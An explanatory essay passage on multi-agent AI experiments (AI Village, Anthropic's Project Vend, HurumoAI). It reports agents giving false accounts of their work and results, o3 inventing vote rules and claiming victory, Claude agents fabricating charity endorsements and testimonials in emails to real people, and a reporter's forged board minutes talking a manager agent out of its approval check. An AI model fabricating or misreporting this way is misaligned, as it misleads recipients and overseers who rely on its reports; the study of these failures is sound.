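o3 had also appointed itself "ops lead" and was giving the other agents instructions. At the suggestion of people in the chat, the agents held a vote on whether to replace it. Sonnet voted to keep o3 and Opus voted against. Gemini was stuck in a computer session and did not vote. o3 declared that under the stated rules a missing vote counted in its favour, but there were no such rules.

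The agents then asked the public in a feedback survey about the event. Without looking at the responses, o3 announced that it had won. Sonnet opened them and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. AI Digest's *Holiday*, the summary of the agents' June break, describes these nine votes as support for rotating the leadership, so they may not have been against o3 in particular. o3 gave up its position and drew up a calendar in which Sonnet led first and o3 last.

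The same agent made the false claim in both cases, and Sonnet was among the agents that heard it each time. Sonnet had created the empty contact file and searched for the list for four days. It had also just voted for o3, so opposition to its leader is unlikely to be why it checked the survey.

The survey was much easier to check than the contact list. The responses were all in one known place, and counting them gave Sonnet a true result to replace the false one. An agent that looked for the contact list and found nothing could easily blame its search, because these agents often misclicked and lost track of documents. People had also asked for the survey result, whereas o3 had presented the list as something the team already had. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

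Another of o3's claims was discredited even faster, in about half an hour. On 25 June, while a visitor was promoting a productivity system, o3 claimed that the team had been using its metrics since March and was working 18 per cent faster. The Village had not started until April. When pressed, o3 admitted that the document with the metrics existed only in its private drafts, and Opus and Sonnet confirmed that they had never seen it.

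### Was it sycophancy?

The organisers removed o3 at the end of November 2025, more than five months after the event. Tekofsky attributes the removal to "months of repeatedly spreading hallucinated information". The profile in AI Digest's *o3*, another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead describes o3 as the team's "essential infrastructure backbone" and does not mention the contact list.

Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the belief in the list to every agent, and describes the agents cheering on each other's mistakes. Over o3's whole time in the Village, the other agents agreed to 96 per cent of the 192 requests from o3 that AI Digest counted, and followed through on 71 per cent. But o3 agreed to all 51 requests it received, so the others were not showing it special deference. These figures also measure agreement to do tasks, which is different from accepting a claim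 as true.

The search may have gone on for so long because the other agents trusted o3 and then trusted their own notes. AI Village offers this explanation, describing the other agents as prone to taking things at face value and writing them into memory. Binksmith similarly said in the interview that o3 could "poison the well" when the others recorded its claims. Their trust was not unreasonable, since most people would believe a colleague who mentioned having a contact list. Sycophancy is a less simple explanation, because an agent that wanted to please everyone should also have given way to the people who kept telling it that the list did not exist, unless agents defer more to each other than to visitors.

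Neither explanation accounts for why the agents ignored other information. While they were planning the event, Gemini emailed all the other agents a picture for the story, but none of them used it or replied. The organisers wrote that they were still exploring why some information entered the agents' collective memory and some did not.

Researchers could test the sycophancy explanation by comparing the transcripts with the agents' memories, both of which are in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*. If Sonnet or Opus noted doubts about the list in its memory while agreeing with o3 in the chat, that would be evidence of sycophancy. If they recorded the list as fact from the start, ordinary trust would be enough to explain how the belief spread.

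## A rejection retold as an endorsement (autumn 2025)

On 20 October 2025, the Village's founder asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a benefits screener, a website where people enter their circumstances and see which government programmes they might qualify for. The screener worked and covered more than 15 programmes in six countries. The agents tried to advertise it on Reddit, which blocked them. On 28 October they switched to emailing charities, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025).

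Heifer International, an American charity that works on hunger and poverty, was the only one to answer, and it said no. Apparently within two days, the agents were telling other charities that Heifer was using their screener worldwide.

### From "declined" to "deploying globally"

AI Village reports that Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received a rejection from a different Heifer representative. Opus understood its letter correctly, but Sonnet reasoned that because Heifer had "engaged with our outreach", it must have read and reviewed the tool. The letter only explained that Heifer could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Kozobarich, who mentions a single reply, thinks it was probably automated, in which case people at Heifer may not have opened the tool.

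Sonnet then passed the misreading on to the other agents, telling them that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already use or approve of a product. According to Kozobarich, the supposed validation was saved to memory as something to include in all future outreach. The agents sent follow-up emails citing Heifer on the same day they found the rejection.

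The claim grew as the agents wrote more emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the site loaded, though o3 had done that. Another email named Heifer's Senior Director as the tester. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the screener, and invented one or two more charities that were about to join. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had until then seemed the most truthful agent in the Village, made much the same claims as Haiku and added that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes. Opus 4.1 eventually wrote of a screener that Heifer had validated and was "deploying globally". Kozobarich quotes an email claiming that Heifer's teams were checking the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90 per cent.

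The agents could have checked this more easily than the contact list in spring, because this time there was a document. Sonnet had its letter in its inbox and could have pasted it into the chat. Opus had its own letter, which contradicted what it was writing.

The misreading also got into the Village's public history. AI Digest's summary of the goal, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, describes Heifer as having "at least reviewed the screener". The model may have copied this from the agents' messages or drawn the same wrong conclusion from the letter. Either way, anyone who used the summary to check the agents' story would have found part of it confirmed.

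### What Opus had in its memory

Opus 4.1's behavior is the hardest to explain because its memory file contained both its own rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof. Memory compression had not removed the rejection, so Opus could see it each time it wrote an email. AI Village calls this doublethink because the model seemed to hold two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The first few emails have a more ordinary explanation. Opus knew that one Heifer representative had turned the tool down, and Sonnet reported that another had also turned it down but thought well of it. A charity can decline a product and still like it, so the two notes did not strictly contradict each other, and Opus had no particular reason to think Sonnet was wrong.

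That does not explain "deploying globally". Nothing in Opus's memory supported the phrase, and the charity had declined the tool. Opus may have been following the usual form of a promotional email, which names a satisfied customer, without limiting itself to what was in its notes. There is a hint of this in a later campaign, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up user numbers. Its only reasoning about them was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which describes their purpose but doesn't address whether they existed.

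Researchers could test this by giving Opus the same memory file and asking it directly whether Heifer had adopted the screener. If it answered no, Opus would have had the correct information but failed to use it in the emails. A better memory system would not fix that, so a person or another program would have to check each outgoing claim against the letter. If it answered yes, Opus would have been relying on Sonnet's report and its own emails instead of the letter.

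### The word game

On 3 November the agents got a new goal, to create a popular daily puzzle game. They built a version of Connections, the New York Times game in which players sort 16 words into four groups, and emailed journalists, podcasters and others about it. The claims grew more exaggerated even though no colleague had misreported a letter this time.

Most of the Claude agents began accurately and started making false claims after about 5 to 10 emails. Sonnet 4.5 did so sooner, telling the maker of a YouTube channel that it had been following the channel "for years", though it had joined the Village only five weeks before the goal began. Haiku wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up exercise, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied testimonials from people who did not exist. The game had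 about 25 visitors in total, according to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*.

Across the two campaigns, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

AI Digest's summary of the word game, again by Sonnet 4.5, is much more positive. It reports that all 60 of Haiku's emails to healthcare organisations arrived and that 29 per cent of emails in that group led to a click. The agents had guessed that the addresses began with "wellness@" and took the lack of bounce messages as proof of delivery, but a mail server can accept a message for an address that nobody reads. The click rate is also hard to reconcile with the visitor count. Clicks from 29 per cent of 60 recipients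 would mean about 17 people, but the same summary attributes at most 57 per cent of the 25 visitors, or about 14, to email of any kind.

### How much the group added

The Claude agents also made up claims about the word game, so they would probably have exaggerated about the screener even if Sonnet had read its letter correctly. Sonnet's message had more effect on which false claim they made. In the poverty campaign, all four Claude agents cited Heifer. For the game, each made up its own supporters, with one citing hospitals and another teachers. A journalist who compared two of the game emails might have become suspicious, but a charity would have found that two Heifer emails agreed.

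AI Village compares the process to a game of telephone that the agents play with their own past selves as well as with each other. An agent that writes dozens of emails in a row can usually see some of the earlier ones. If it described a charity as interested in the last email, it may describe the charity as a partner in the next. This could happen even with only one agent, and it would explain why the word-game emails started well and got worse. If this explanation is right, writing each email in a fresh session from the original documents should prevent much of the drift.

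The two campaigns are not a clean experiment. The second began three days after the first ended, with the same agents and memory files. If those files still contained the advice to use social proof in all future outreach, Sonnet's misreading could have affected the word game too. The four Claude models also have similar training, so they might share a habit of exaggerating without learning it from each other.

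The other models provide limited evidence. GPT-5 sent only seven emails, which repeated the Heifer claim and included made-up endorsements. AI Village suspects it would have got worse if it had sent dozens. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote seven, all truthful, but this is weak evidence that an agent can read its colleagues' exaggerations every day without repeating them. According to AI Digest's account of the poverty goal, Gemini spent the campaign failing to get its email to work, so it may only ever have written about the game. The Claude agents were also just starting to drift at about seven emails.

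Some evidence suggests that the habit comes from the models themselves. Haiku had joined the Village on 22 October, only a week before the Heifer emails, so it began inventing partners without months of exposure to the other agents. More than a year later, AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, a profile by a newer Claude model, describes it as still reporting success first and verifying later. In one case in 2026, Haiku announced an inventory of 131 items from 10 agents. The inventory actually held 81 items from 7 agents, and Haiku corrected its figures only after another agent, GPT-5.2, asked.

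### A warning that was wrong

Warnings between agents can go wrong, even though they seem sensible when agents often believe things that are not true. Zack Davis, who had been following the Village as a reader, describes one such case, from 27 November 2025, in *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025).

The agents were writing blogs that month. Davis had commented on a post by Claude Opus 4.5, asking whether an AI trained to follow instructions was too gullible for long projects among other agents. One of Davis's examples was a stranger who had told Opus it was vital to remember a line by the poet W. B. Yeats. Opus had put the line in its memory file under the heading "CRITICAL".

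Opus replied to the comment and mentioned this in the group chat at 10:29. Twelve minutes later, Sonnet 4.5 said it would answer the question Davis had asked "on my Substack", as it had "mentioned earlier". It had confused itself with Opus, as the Claude agents often did, perhaps because their names are so similar. Sonnet then searched all four of its posts, found no such comment, and at 10:54 announced the "FOURTH FALSE COMPLETION" of the day, its term for work an agent wrongly believes it has done. It added that agents should always verify their sources.

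Sonnet had searched thoroughly, but on the wrong blog. Opus noticed this at 10:58, writing that the comment would have been on its own post, not Sonnet's, but that it still needed to check whether it had imagined its reply. It looked and found an icon with a "1" next to it, a sign that there was a reply. When it clicked the icon, an empty form for a new comment opened. Opus took the empty form as proof that it had never replied, told the other agents that it had hallucinated, and posted another reply.

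When it tried to view this new reply, it reached the main page and saw that it had replied before. It still published a post about gullibility that repeated the claim that it had hallucinated, while admitting that the situation was "more complicated". After a reader pointed out that both replies were there, it withdrew the claim at 12:01, a little over an hour after the false alarm began.

Davis saw this as Opus gullibly believing Sonnet. That seems mostly right, although Opus did check, and a confusing web page contributed to the mistake. Sonnet's warning affected how Opus read the page. Without it, an agent that remembered replying and saw a "1" would have had little reason to treat an empty form as evidence of a hallucination. Sonnet had also announced three false completions earlier that day, which made a fourth more believable.

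A warning from another agent can be wrong for the same reasons as any other claim. In Tekofsky's second example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports of broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers. A useful warning would include enough detail for the recipient to repeat the check, such as the address of the page. Sonnet's warning did name the place it had searched, which let Opus spot the mistake, but spotting it was not enough.

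Readers of Davis's account disagreed about how long such confusion would last. One guessed that it would stop within a year, as larger models became able to keep track of more corrections. Another replied that it would still happen in more complicated situations and be harder to notice there. A year later, AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes that agent as a compulsive verifier that sometimes raises false alarms. This does not settle the disagreement, because the prediction was about Sonnet 4.5's successors.

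### Were the agents lying?

By November 2025, AI Village had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and had not noticed any agent writing in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then doing so. The invented partnerships led the team to review 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. Tekofsky reports that they found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. The fabrications included fake web addresses and actions the agents had never taken.

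The 64 cases amount to about one per 1,700 summaries. This rate doesn't measure how many falsehoods were deliberate, because much of an agent's reasoning is about where to click next. The share of false statements that followed a stated intention would be more useful, but Tekofsky does not give the number of false statements. The 64 cases are also a minimum, since a summary can leave out a stated intention and an agent can mislead people without stating one.

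The team found no such intention behind the Heifer emails, which favours error over deception. But simple error does not fit well either, because random mistakes should make an agent's work sound worse about as often as better. The published Heifer claims all erred in the agents' favour, and Binksmith, discussing a different goal, had the impression that agents hallucinate success much more often than failure. Gemini was a partial exception, because it tended to blame its failures on bugs and give up. One possibility between error and deception is that training rewards convincing reports, so models write them out of habit, without planning to mislead.

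The charities were misinformed in either case, but the difference matters for preventing it from happening again. A monitor that looked for stated intentions to deceive would have found none in the reasoning behind the Heifer emails, while one that compared the emails with the rejection letters would have caught the false endorsements.

### The Village's verdict on 2025

Tekofsky's retrospective covers 16 goals and 19 models between April and December 2025. It concludes that working as a group can make agents better or worse at a task. Its main example of improvement is a week in August when seven agents competed to complete as many computer games as they could.

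The team's rerun without a shared chat showed that agents were more likely to switch games when they could read each other's announcements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried chess, solitaire, sudoku and Minesweeper before it followed Claude Opus 4 to 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles. The game suits agents because it needs only four keys. Sonnet scored 3,076 points, slightly more than Opus 4's 3,036. Copying was less useful to Grok 4, which followed GPT-5 to Minesweeper, where GPT-5's moves were probably no better than random.

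The gains were also small in absolute terms, because no agent completed a game all week. Claude Opus 4.1 announced that it had won at mahjong solitaire, but Binksmith found that it had never matched a pair of tiles. AI Digest's Village timeline nevertheless lists Opus 4.1 as the likely winner for finishing that game, in another summary by Sonnet 4.5. An agent that relied on announcements like this to decide what to copy could easily have copied a failure.

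Newer models had improved a lot in less than a year and no longer showed some of the old failures. Tekofsky had not seen GPT-5.2 invent resources or abandon its goals for spreadsheets, both of which o3 had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, whereas Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. Opus 4.5 worked about twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It played 15 chess games and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed 8 of each.

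GPT-5.2 only came out in December, however, so its clean record covered a short period. The new models also had oddities. Gemini 3 Pro emptied its inbox by archiving every message, and seemed to believe that a human who needed coffee was operating its computer. Opus 4.5 was fast and reliable, but it was the agent that gave up a true belief because Sonnet told it to worry.

Tekofsky also reports that a single agent pursuing one of the Village's goals alone was typically about as effective as the whole group. By then the Village was running 11 agents at once, so on these goals the other ten added little that the organisers could see. Tekofsky bases this finding on a few experiments and does not publish the scores.

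The goals may have been hard to divide among several agents, or the group's distractions may have cancelled out its advantages. Tekofsky suspects that the best models would do better alone, because weaker ones derail them. Davis saw something like this in late November, when most of the Village was supposed to be blogging but was instead repairing software left over from the poverty goal. Someone in the project's forum for spectators explained that o3 had been working on something of its own and had somehow drawn the others into helping.

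## The manager agent in Anthropic's shop (late 2025)

Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with an office shop run by an AI agent, is an early case of one agent reviewing another with real money at stake. An agent called Claudius ran the shop, which began as a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in San Francisco. In the second half of 2025, a manager agent called Seymour Cash joined, with the power to approve or refuse Claudius's financial decisions. No agent in the AI Village had the job of approving the others' work.

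### Why Claudius got a manager

In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and worked alone. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who ordered things and haggled with it on Slack, a workplace chat application. Anthropic reported that Claudius handed out discount codes to people who asked, gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost. One employee asked why it gave staff 25 per cent off when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius praised the question and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

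Employees also lied to Claudius. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's models, says a colleague got $200 out of Claudius by claiming that it had already promised a discount.

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, then changed most of the shop at once. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It got customer records, a web browser, an inventory list that showed what it had paid for each item, and a way to collect money before ordering. It also got a manager, a second agent named Cash. Andon Labs prompted Cash to put profit first because a model trained as a helpful assistant tends to say yes when somebody asks for something free, as Lukas Petersson, a founder of the company, explained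 on the podcast Latent Space.

Cash had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel reserved for the two agents. In one message there, Cash congratulated Claudius on reaching 208 per cent of a revenue target and told it that every financial decision needed Cash's approval and that nothing could sell at a margin below 50 per cent.

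The same message gave a quarterly target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80. The error was small, but Cash's job was to monitor the figures.

### About 900 requests

Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, and approved about eight times as many. That implies more than 900 requests in total, of which Cash approved roughly 89 per cent.

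The 89 per cent approval rate doesn't measure how many of Claudius's mistakes got through, because not every request was a mistake. A customer whose order never arrives, for example, should get a refund. If one request in nine was unreasonable and Cash refused exactly those, its review was perfect. If half were unreasonable and all its refusals were correct, it caught only 22 per cent of the bad ones. As in the theory of review in series, what matters is whether the second reviewer turns down bad proposals more often than good ones, which can't be worked out from an approval rate alone.

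Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after Cash arrived, and the number of items given away halved. Refusals can explain only a small part of this. If Cash had refused discounts at the same rate as everything else, and Claudius had requested them as often as it used to give them, discounts would have fallen by about 11 per cent. Claudius may have requested fewer discounts because it needed approval. But in the same report, Anthropic also credits better prompts with curbing unwise discounts, and better prompts would have worked without a manager.

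Refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled, replaced some of the discounts. Anthropic points out that both meant giving up the revenue entirely, whereas a discount gives up part of it. If a shop gave 100 discounts of $4 and ten refunds of $20 a month, cutting discounts by 80 per cent and tripling refunds would raise the total cost from $600 to $680. If it started with only two refunds a month, the same changes would lower the cost from $440 to $200. Anthropic has not published the amounts, so the shop's total cost could have risen or fallen. Cash's targets may have encouraged the switch, since a discounted item can count as a sale at a loss and a refund may not count as a sale at all.

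Growth also makes these figures harder to interpret. The shop added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and more sales bring more refunds even if customers are no more likely to get one. The fall in discounts is more impressive given this growth. Anthropic thought the business may have started making money "in spite of the CEO".

Axel Backlund, Petersson's co-founder, told Latent Space how Cash came to approve so many requests. Cash would start out strict about margins. Claudius would reply that this particular customer was in a difficult situation, Cash would agree to an exception, and after more discussion the two would hold the same view. Graham told CBS News that the two agents negotiated until they settled on a price. Customers had already persuaded Claudius, which passed their arguments on to Cash in these discussions, though a human manager might be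 persuaded in the same way by a trusted employee.

### Talking through the night

Sometimes the staff arrived in the morning to find that Cash and Claudius had been writing to each other all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement", writing that the business had gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius called this perfect and sent the same figures back as a list of "completion metrics", adding that 27 notes documented the journey.

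The shop had machines on two continents, and no business has an infinite pipeline. Yet Claudius laid out its reply like a report of results, and to anyone who read only that message, it would have seemed to confirm Cash's claims. This happened without any customer or colleague supplying a false document.

Petersson attributes the episode to the two agents' contexts, which after a few hours of conversation contained mostly their own messages and little from the outside world. Anthropic compares it to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", a drift into spiritual language that it had described earlier in Claude models. Andon Labs later grouped the agents' messages by similarity, and a model labelled one of the groups as religious and existential.

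Evan Ratliff, a journalist who had set up his own company of agents, is more cautious. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic has not released the full prompts, and that a passing mention of philosophy in a prompt can be enough to start agents talking about it. His own agents stuck to start-up talk, although their conversations lasted an hour at most. Anthropic eventually stopped the night-time rambling with firmer prompts, so it may have been easier to fix than the habit of agreeing to exceptions.

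### The onion contract

A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius to consider a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Neither agent objected. Cash called the idea "brilliant" and drew up terms for 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price was higher than $0.65, the shop would pay the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. Cash added that the same arrangement could work for other bulk purchases.

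Another employee then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised.

Many human shopkeepers have never heard of the Onion Futures Act, so we can learn little about agents from their missing it. Even if the contract had been legal, it would have been a poor one, because the shop would have sold no onions and charged no fee. Cash had found bulk prices between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound. At the top of that range the shop would have owed the engineer $60, at the bottom it would have received $60, and at Cash's middle estimate it would have made nothing. Cash could have refused the contract just by applying its rule about margins.

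The correction was quick, whereas the Village's agents spent days looking for the contact list. The employee named a specific law that the agents could look up, and their notes were not yet full of references to onions.

### The board meeting that never took place

In November 2025, Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) includes some of the agents' messages to each other. After a week with Claudius alone, the newsroom got the version with Cash. At first, that version refused to cut prices.

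Then Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, posted forged minutes of a board meeting. In them, the board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius relayed this to Cash but warned that the minutes appeared fabricated and looked like an attempt at fraud. Cash told Claudius to get one of four named people to confirm the meeting on the record, and not to follow any instructions in the minutes until then.

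Both agents had therefore recognised the forgery and agreed on a sensible next step. But after more discussion with Claudius, Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything in the machine became free.

The newspaper doesn't report what the agents wrote in between, or whether any of the four people confirmed the meeting, so it is hard to say which agent gave way first. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context had filled up, which makes a model more likely to lose track of its goals and rules. If so, the demand for proof may have disappeared the same way doubts disappear from summaries. Graham also said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions of Claude Anthropic's customers use.

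Cash's proposed check was weaker than it looked. The forged minutes named people in the newsroom's chat as board members, and Cash wanted confirmation from people in that chat. If Cash took the four names from the minutes, the forger had chosen who would be asked. One of the four was called Rob, presumably Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, who had already persuaded the earlier Claudius to stop charging by citing a company rule that did not exist. Andon Labs, which had built the system, could have told Cash whether there was a board.

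### Did they fail because they were the same model?

Anthropic concluded that Cash shared many of Claudius's "deficiencies and blind spots", which made sense because both ran on the same model. Anthropic had already warned in its report on the first phase, when Claudius had no manager, that agents based on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

The onion contract fits this explanation best, since neither agent saw anything wrong with it. The other cases fit less well because Cash wrote the rule about margins, refused more than a hundred requests and demanded proof of the board meeting. It could evidently recognize these problems at least some of the time, but then reasoned itself out of acting on them.

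Petersson blames the conversation as well as the model. He suspects that both agents remained helpful assistants however Andon Labs prompted them, and that this showed when they spent hours talking mainly to each other. The two explanations overlap, because copies of a model share an eagerness to please, but they suggest different remedies. A manager running on another company's model should have caught more if the main problem was the shared model. If the main problem was the conversation, another company's helpful assistant might have given in too, and it would have been better to show Cash each request once, with the sales records, and have it decide without discussion.

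Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs describes testing these alternatives in the shop. Earlier evidence shows that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so changing the model might not have been enough.

Later events also count against the shared model as a full explanation. By June 2026, according to Backlund, the shop was running on the latest Sonnet model and the two agents had divided the work quite well. Cash handled new projects, such as a mystery box, and Claudius handled everyday requests. Claudius had also become better at not quoting prices that were too low, so a manager had less to catch. This is evidence that two agents on similar models can work together, but it doesn't show that Cash had become a better reviewer.

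The two agents still interfered with each other's work. In one case that Backlund recalled, Cash was strict enough but gave its instruction too late. It told Claudius not to make a purchase, but Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message until it had paid. Claudius's cheerful announcement of the purchase appeared just below Cash's instruction, and Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed.

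### Too many changes at once

Nobody ran the same shop with and without Cash, so the figures don't isolate the manager's effect. The models, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases were not clearly separated. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced discounts even without Cash.

The timing doesn't show whether the manager caused the improvement either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart showing that the shop made a profit every week from October 2025. Cash's message about third-quarter revenue suggests that the manager was already working before then. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, so the better model may have contributed more to the improvement than the manager did.

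At the newspaper, the switch from Claudius alone to Claudius with Cash looks more like a comparison with and without a manager, but the model changed from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 at the same time, and the reporters had already had a week of practice. Both versions ended up giving everything away.

Cash therefore seems to have let through errors that it had the information to stop. One can only guess why it did so, or whether the shop would have made more money without it. Backlund said that Andon Labs had not explored enough which arrangements of agents work. The company has since gone further and let a lead agent hire a café's barista, according to Fortune (2026).

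### Why a checklist helped more

Anthropic found that making Claudius follow a procedure was one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, it would answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic then instructed it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both were more realistic.

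This was an external check, because a supplier's web page gives the same price whatever the customer's situation, and the inventory list showed what Claudius had paid. But in the discussions Backlund describes, Cash heard about a customer's difficult situation from Claudius, so Cash's review added a second opinion but often no new facts.

A procedure also doesn't depend on an agent remembering a lesson. In the first phase, Claudius agreed to stop offering discount codes, then started offering them again. An instruction included in every prompt still reaches the agent when its notes about the last mistake are lost. Anthropic calls this institutional memory and says it rediscovered the value of bureaucracy.

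Claudius could check the cost of onions, and Cash did look up two suppliers, but the procedure did not require either agent to check whether the contract was legal. A checklist mostly prevents errors that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic's shop also kept a person involved in purchases, because Claudius could not pay by itself during this phase.

Another new agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Anthropic thinks Clothius helped partly because the roles were clearly separate, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Specialisation also reduces a problem Backlund mentions, that a single agent might have to jump between ten open Slack conversations about different orders at different stages. Andon Labs also split Claudius into parallel branches, each handling one conversation and sharing some memory with the others.

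Clothius could be as inclined to please as Claudius and still be useful, because it could keep Claudius from losing track of a T-shirt order without disagreeing with it. Cash's job, by contrast, was to refuse requests that Claudius was inclined to approve.

There is still little evidence that Clothius helped. The Decoder reports a profit margin of more than 40 per cent on Clothius's stress balls, the most popular custom product, but customers wanted merchandise anyway. Some tungsten cubes also became profitable, which was much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver. Hats with the shop's logo sold at a loss of about 50 per cent, and Anthropic is not sure why they were so cheap. If Cash's rule about margins was still in force, neither the specialist nor the manager applied it.

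### HurumoAI

The agents at Ratliff's company, HurumoAI, made up events, whereas Cash and Claudius mostly misjudged what to allow. Ratliff started the company in June 2025 and described it in *WIRED* that November and in his podcast, *Shell Game*. Its five agents included Kyle, the chief executive; Megan, the head of marketing; and Ash, the chief technology officer. They could email, phone and message one another.

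After each conversation, the software added a summary to the agent's memory file, a Google document. When Ratliff asked Kyle about its past, Kyle said it had gone to Stanford and worked at two start-ups. None of this was in its prompt, but the software added it to the file, which Kyle consulted before later conversations. Each time Kyle repeated the story, the file gained another entry supporting it. By early 2026, Ratliff thought the file was about 300 pages long.

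Invented work was more of a nuisance. StationLM's *The Startup Chronicles* (2025), a transcript of one of the podcast's episodes, includes a phone call that Ash made to Ratliff while he was at lunch. Ash said it had just spoken with Megan and that user testing had finished on Friday, though there had been none. It also said that a colleague called Alex had made the mobile version 40 per cent faster in a day and that Sarah's marketing materials were ready for review, but neither Alex nor Sarah existed.

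Ash may have got some of this from Megan, or may have invented that conversation too. Either way, mentioning Megan made it sound as though two colleagues backed the report. When Ratliff objected, Ash admitted it had no current information and later sent him an unprompted apology.

The apology did not solve the problem. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that anything an agent made up became a permanent fact in its memory. Ratliff had told the agents to state only facts that were in their memory. They ignored this, but even if they had obeyed, the instruction would not have excluded inventions already stored there.

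The agents could also turn a joke into a plan. In StationLM's *Outdoor Debugging* (2025), the transcript of an earlier episode, they chatted about weekend hikes they could not have taken, and Ratliff remarked that it sounded like "an offsite in the making". Two hours later, they had exchanged more than 150 messages about routes, dates and strategy sessions with ocean views. His requests to stop only prompted more messages, because every incoming message triggered a reply. They stopped only when they had used up $30 of credit. In a phone call, one agent told another that it was helping to organise the trip for the first weekend in July, and the two discussed what to wear.

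Two agents with the same model and randomness setting had responded to the hiking idea in almost identical words. Ratliff noticed such similar replies most often before the agents' memories had filled up. Anthropic attributed Cash's blind spots to a similar overlap.

Structure helped here too. Ratliff's technical adviser, Matty Bohacek, wrote a program that ran meetings, gave each agent a limited number of turns and recorded a summary afterwards. After about a dozen meetings the agents had a logo idea that Ratliff liked, and according to Rock-Torcivia, the company had a working prototype of its app within three months. Limiting turns saved money and kept the agents on the subject, but it did not make their statements true, and the program copied its summaries into their memories whether or not the summaries were true.

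That left Ratliff to check what the agents told him. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he estimates that about 10 per cent of it was made up. If each statement had an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, a report with ten statements would be entirely true only about 35 per cent of the time. The false statements probably came in clusters, as in Ash's call, so the share of entirely true reports may have been higher. Ratliff could not tell beforehand which reports were true, and Rock-Torcivia writes that being the only human executive made more work for him. Ratliff caught the falsehoods in Ash's report during lunch because he already knew that the product had no back end.

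## Measuring whether a coordinating agent contains errors (from December 2025)

In December 2025, researchers from Google and academia used standard tests to compare agents with and without a coordinator, a comparison nobody had made in Anthropic's shop. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to teams arranged in four ways. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports that agents working without contact amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a coordinator.

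The coordinator made almost no difference to how often the teams failed. These figures don't measure how often teams failed, so they don't show that the coordinator stopped about three quarters of the errors.

### Five arrangements and six benchmarks

The simplest arrangement is a single agent that does everything itself. In the independent arrangement, three agents work separately and the software joins their results without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator hands out work to three agents and combines their results, for up to five rounds. In the decentralised arrangement, three agents debate for three rounds to reach a consensus, without a coordinator. The hybrid arrangement has an orchestrator but also lets the agents exchange some messages with each other.

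The first version of the study used four benchmarks. Finance Agent has questions for an entry-level analyst, BrowseComp-Plus requires finding facts scattered over several websites, Workbench simulates office tasks such as calendar entries and emails, and PlanCraft has agents make objects in the game Minecraft. With nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the study covered 180 configurations. A revised version in 2026 added SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix faults in real software, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line. Anthropic had retired one of the nine models by then, so the total rose only to 260. Each new benchmark used only 20 tasks, against 50 to 100 for the others, so a single task on it shifts a configuration's score by five percentage points.

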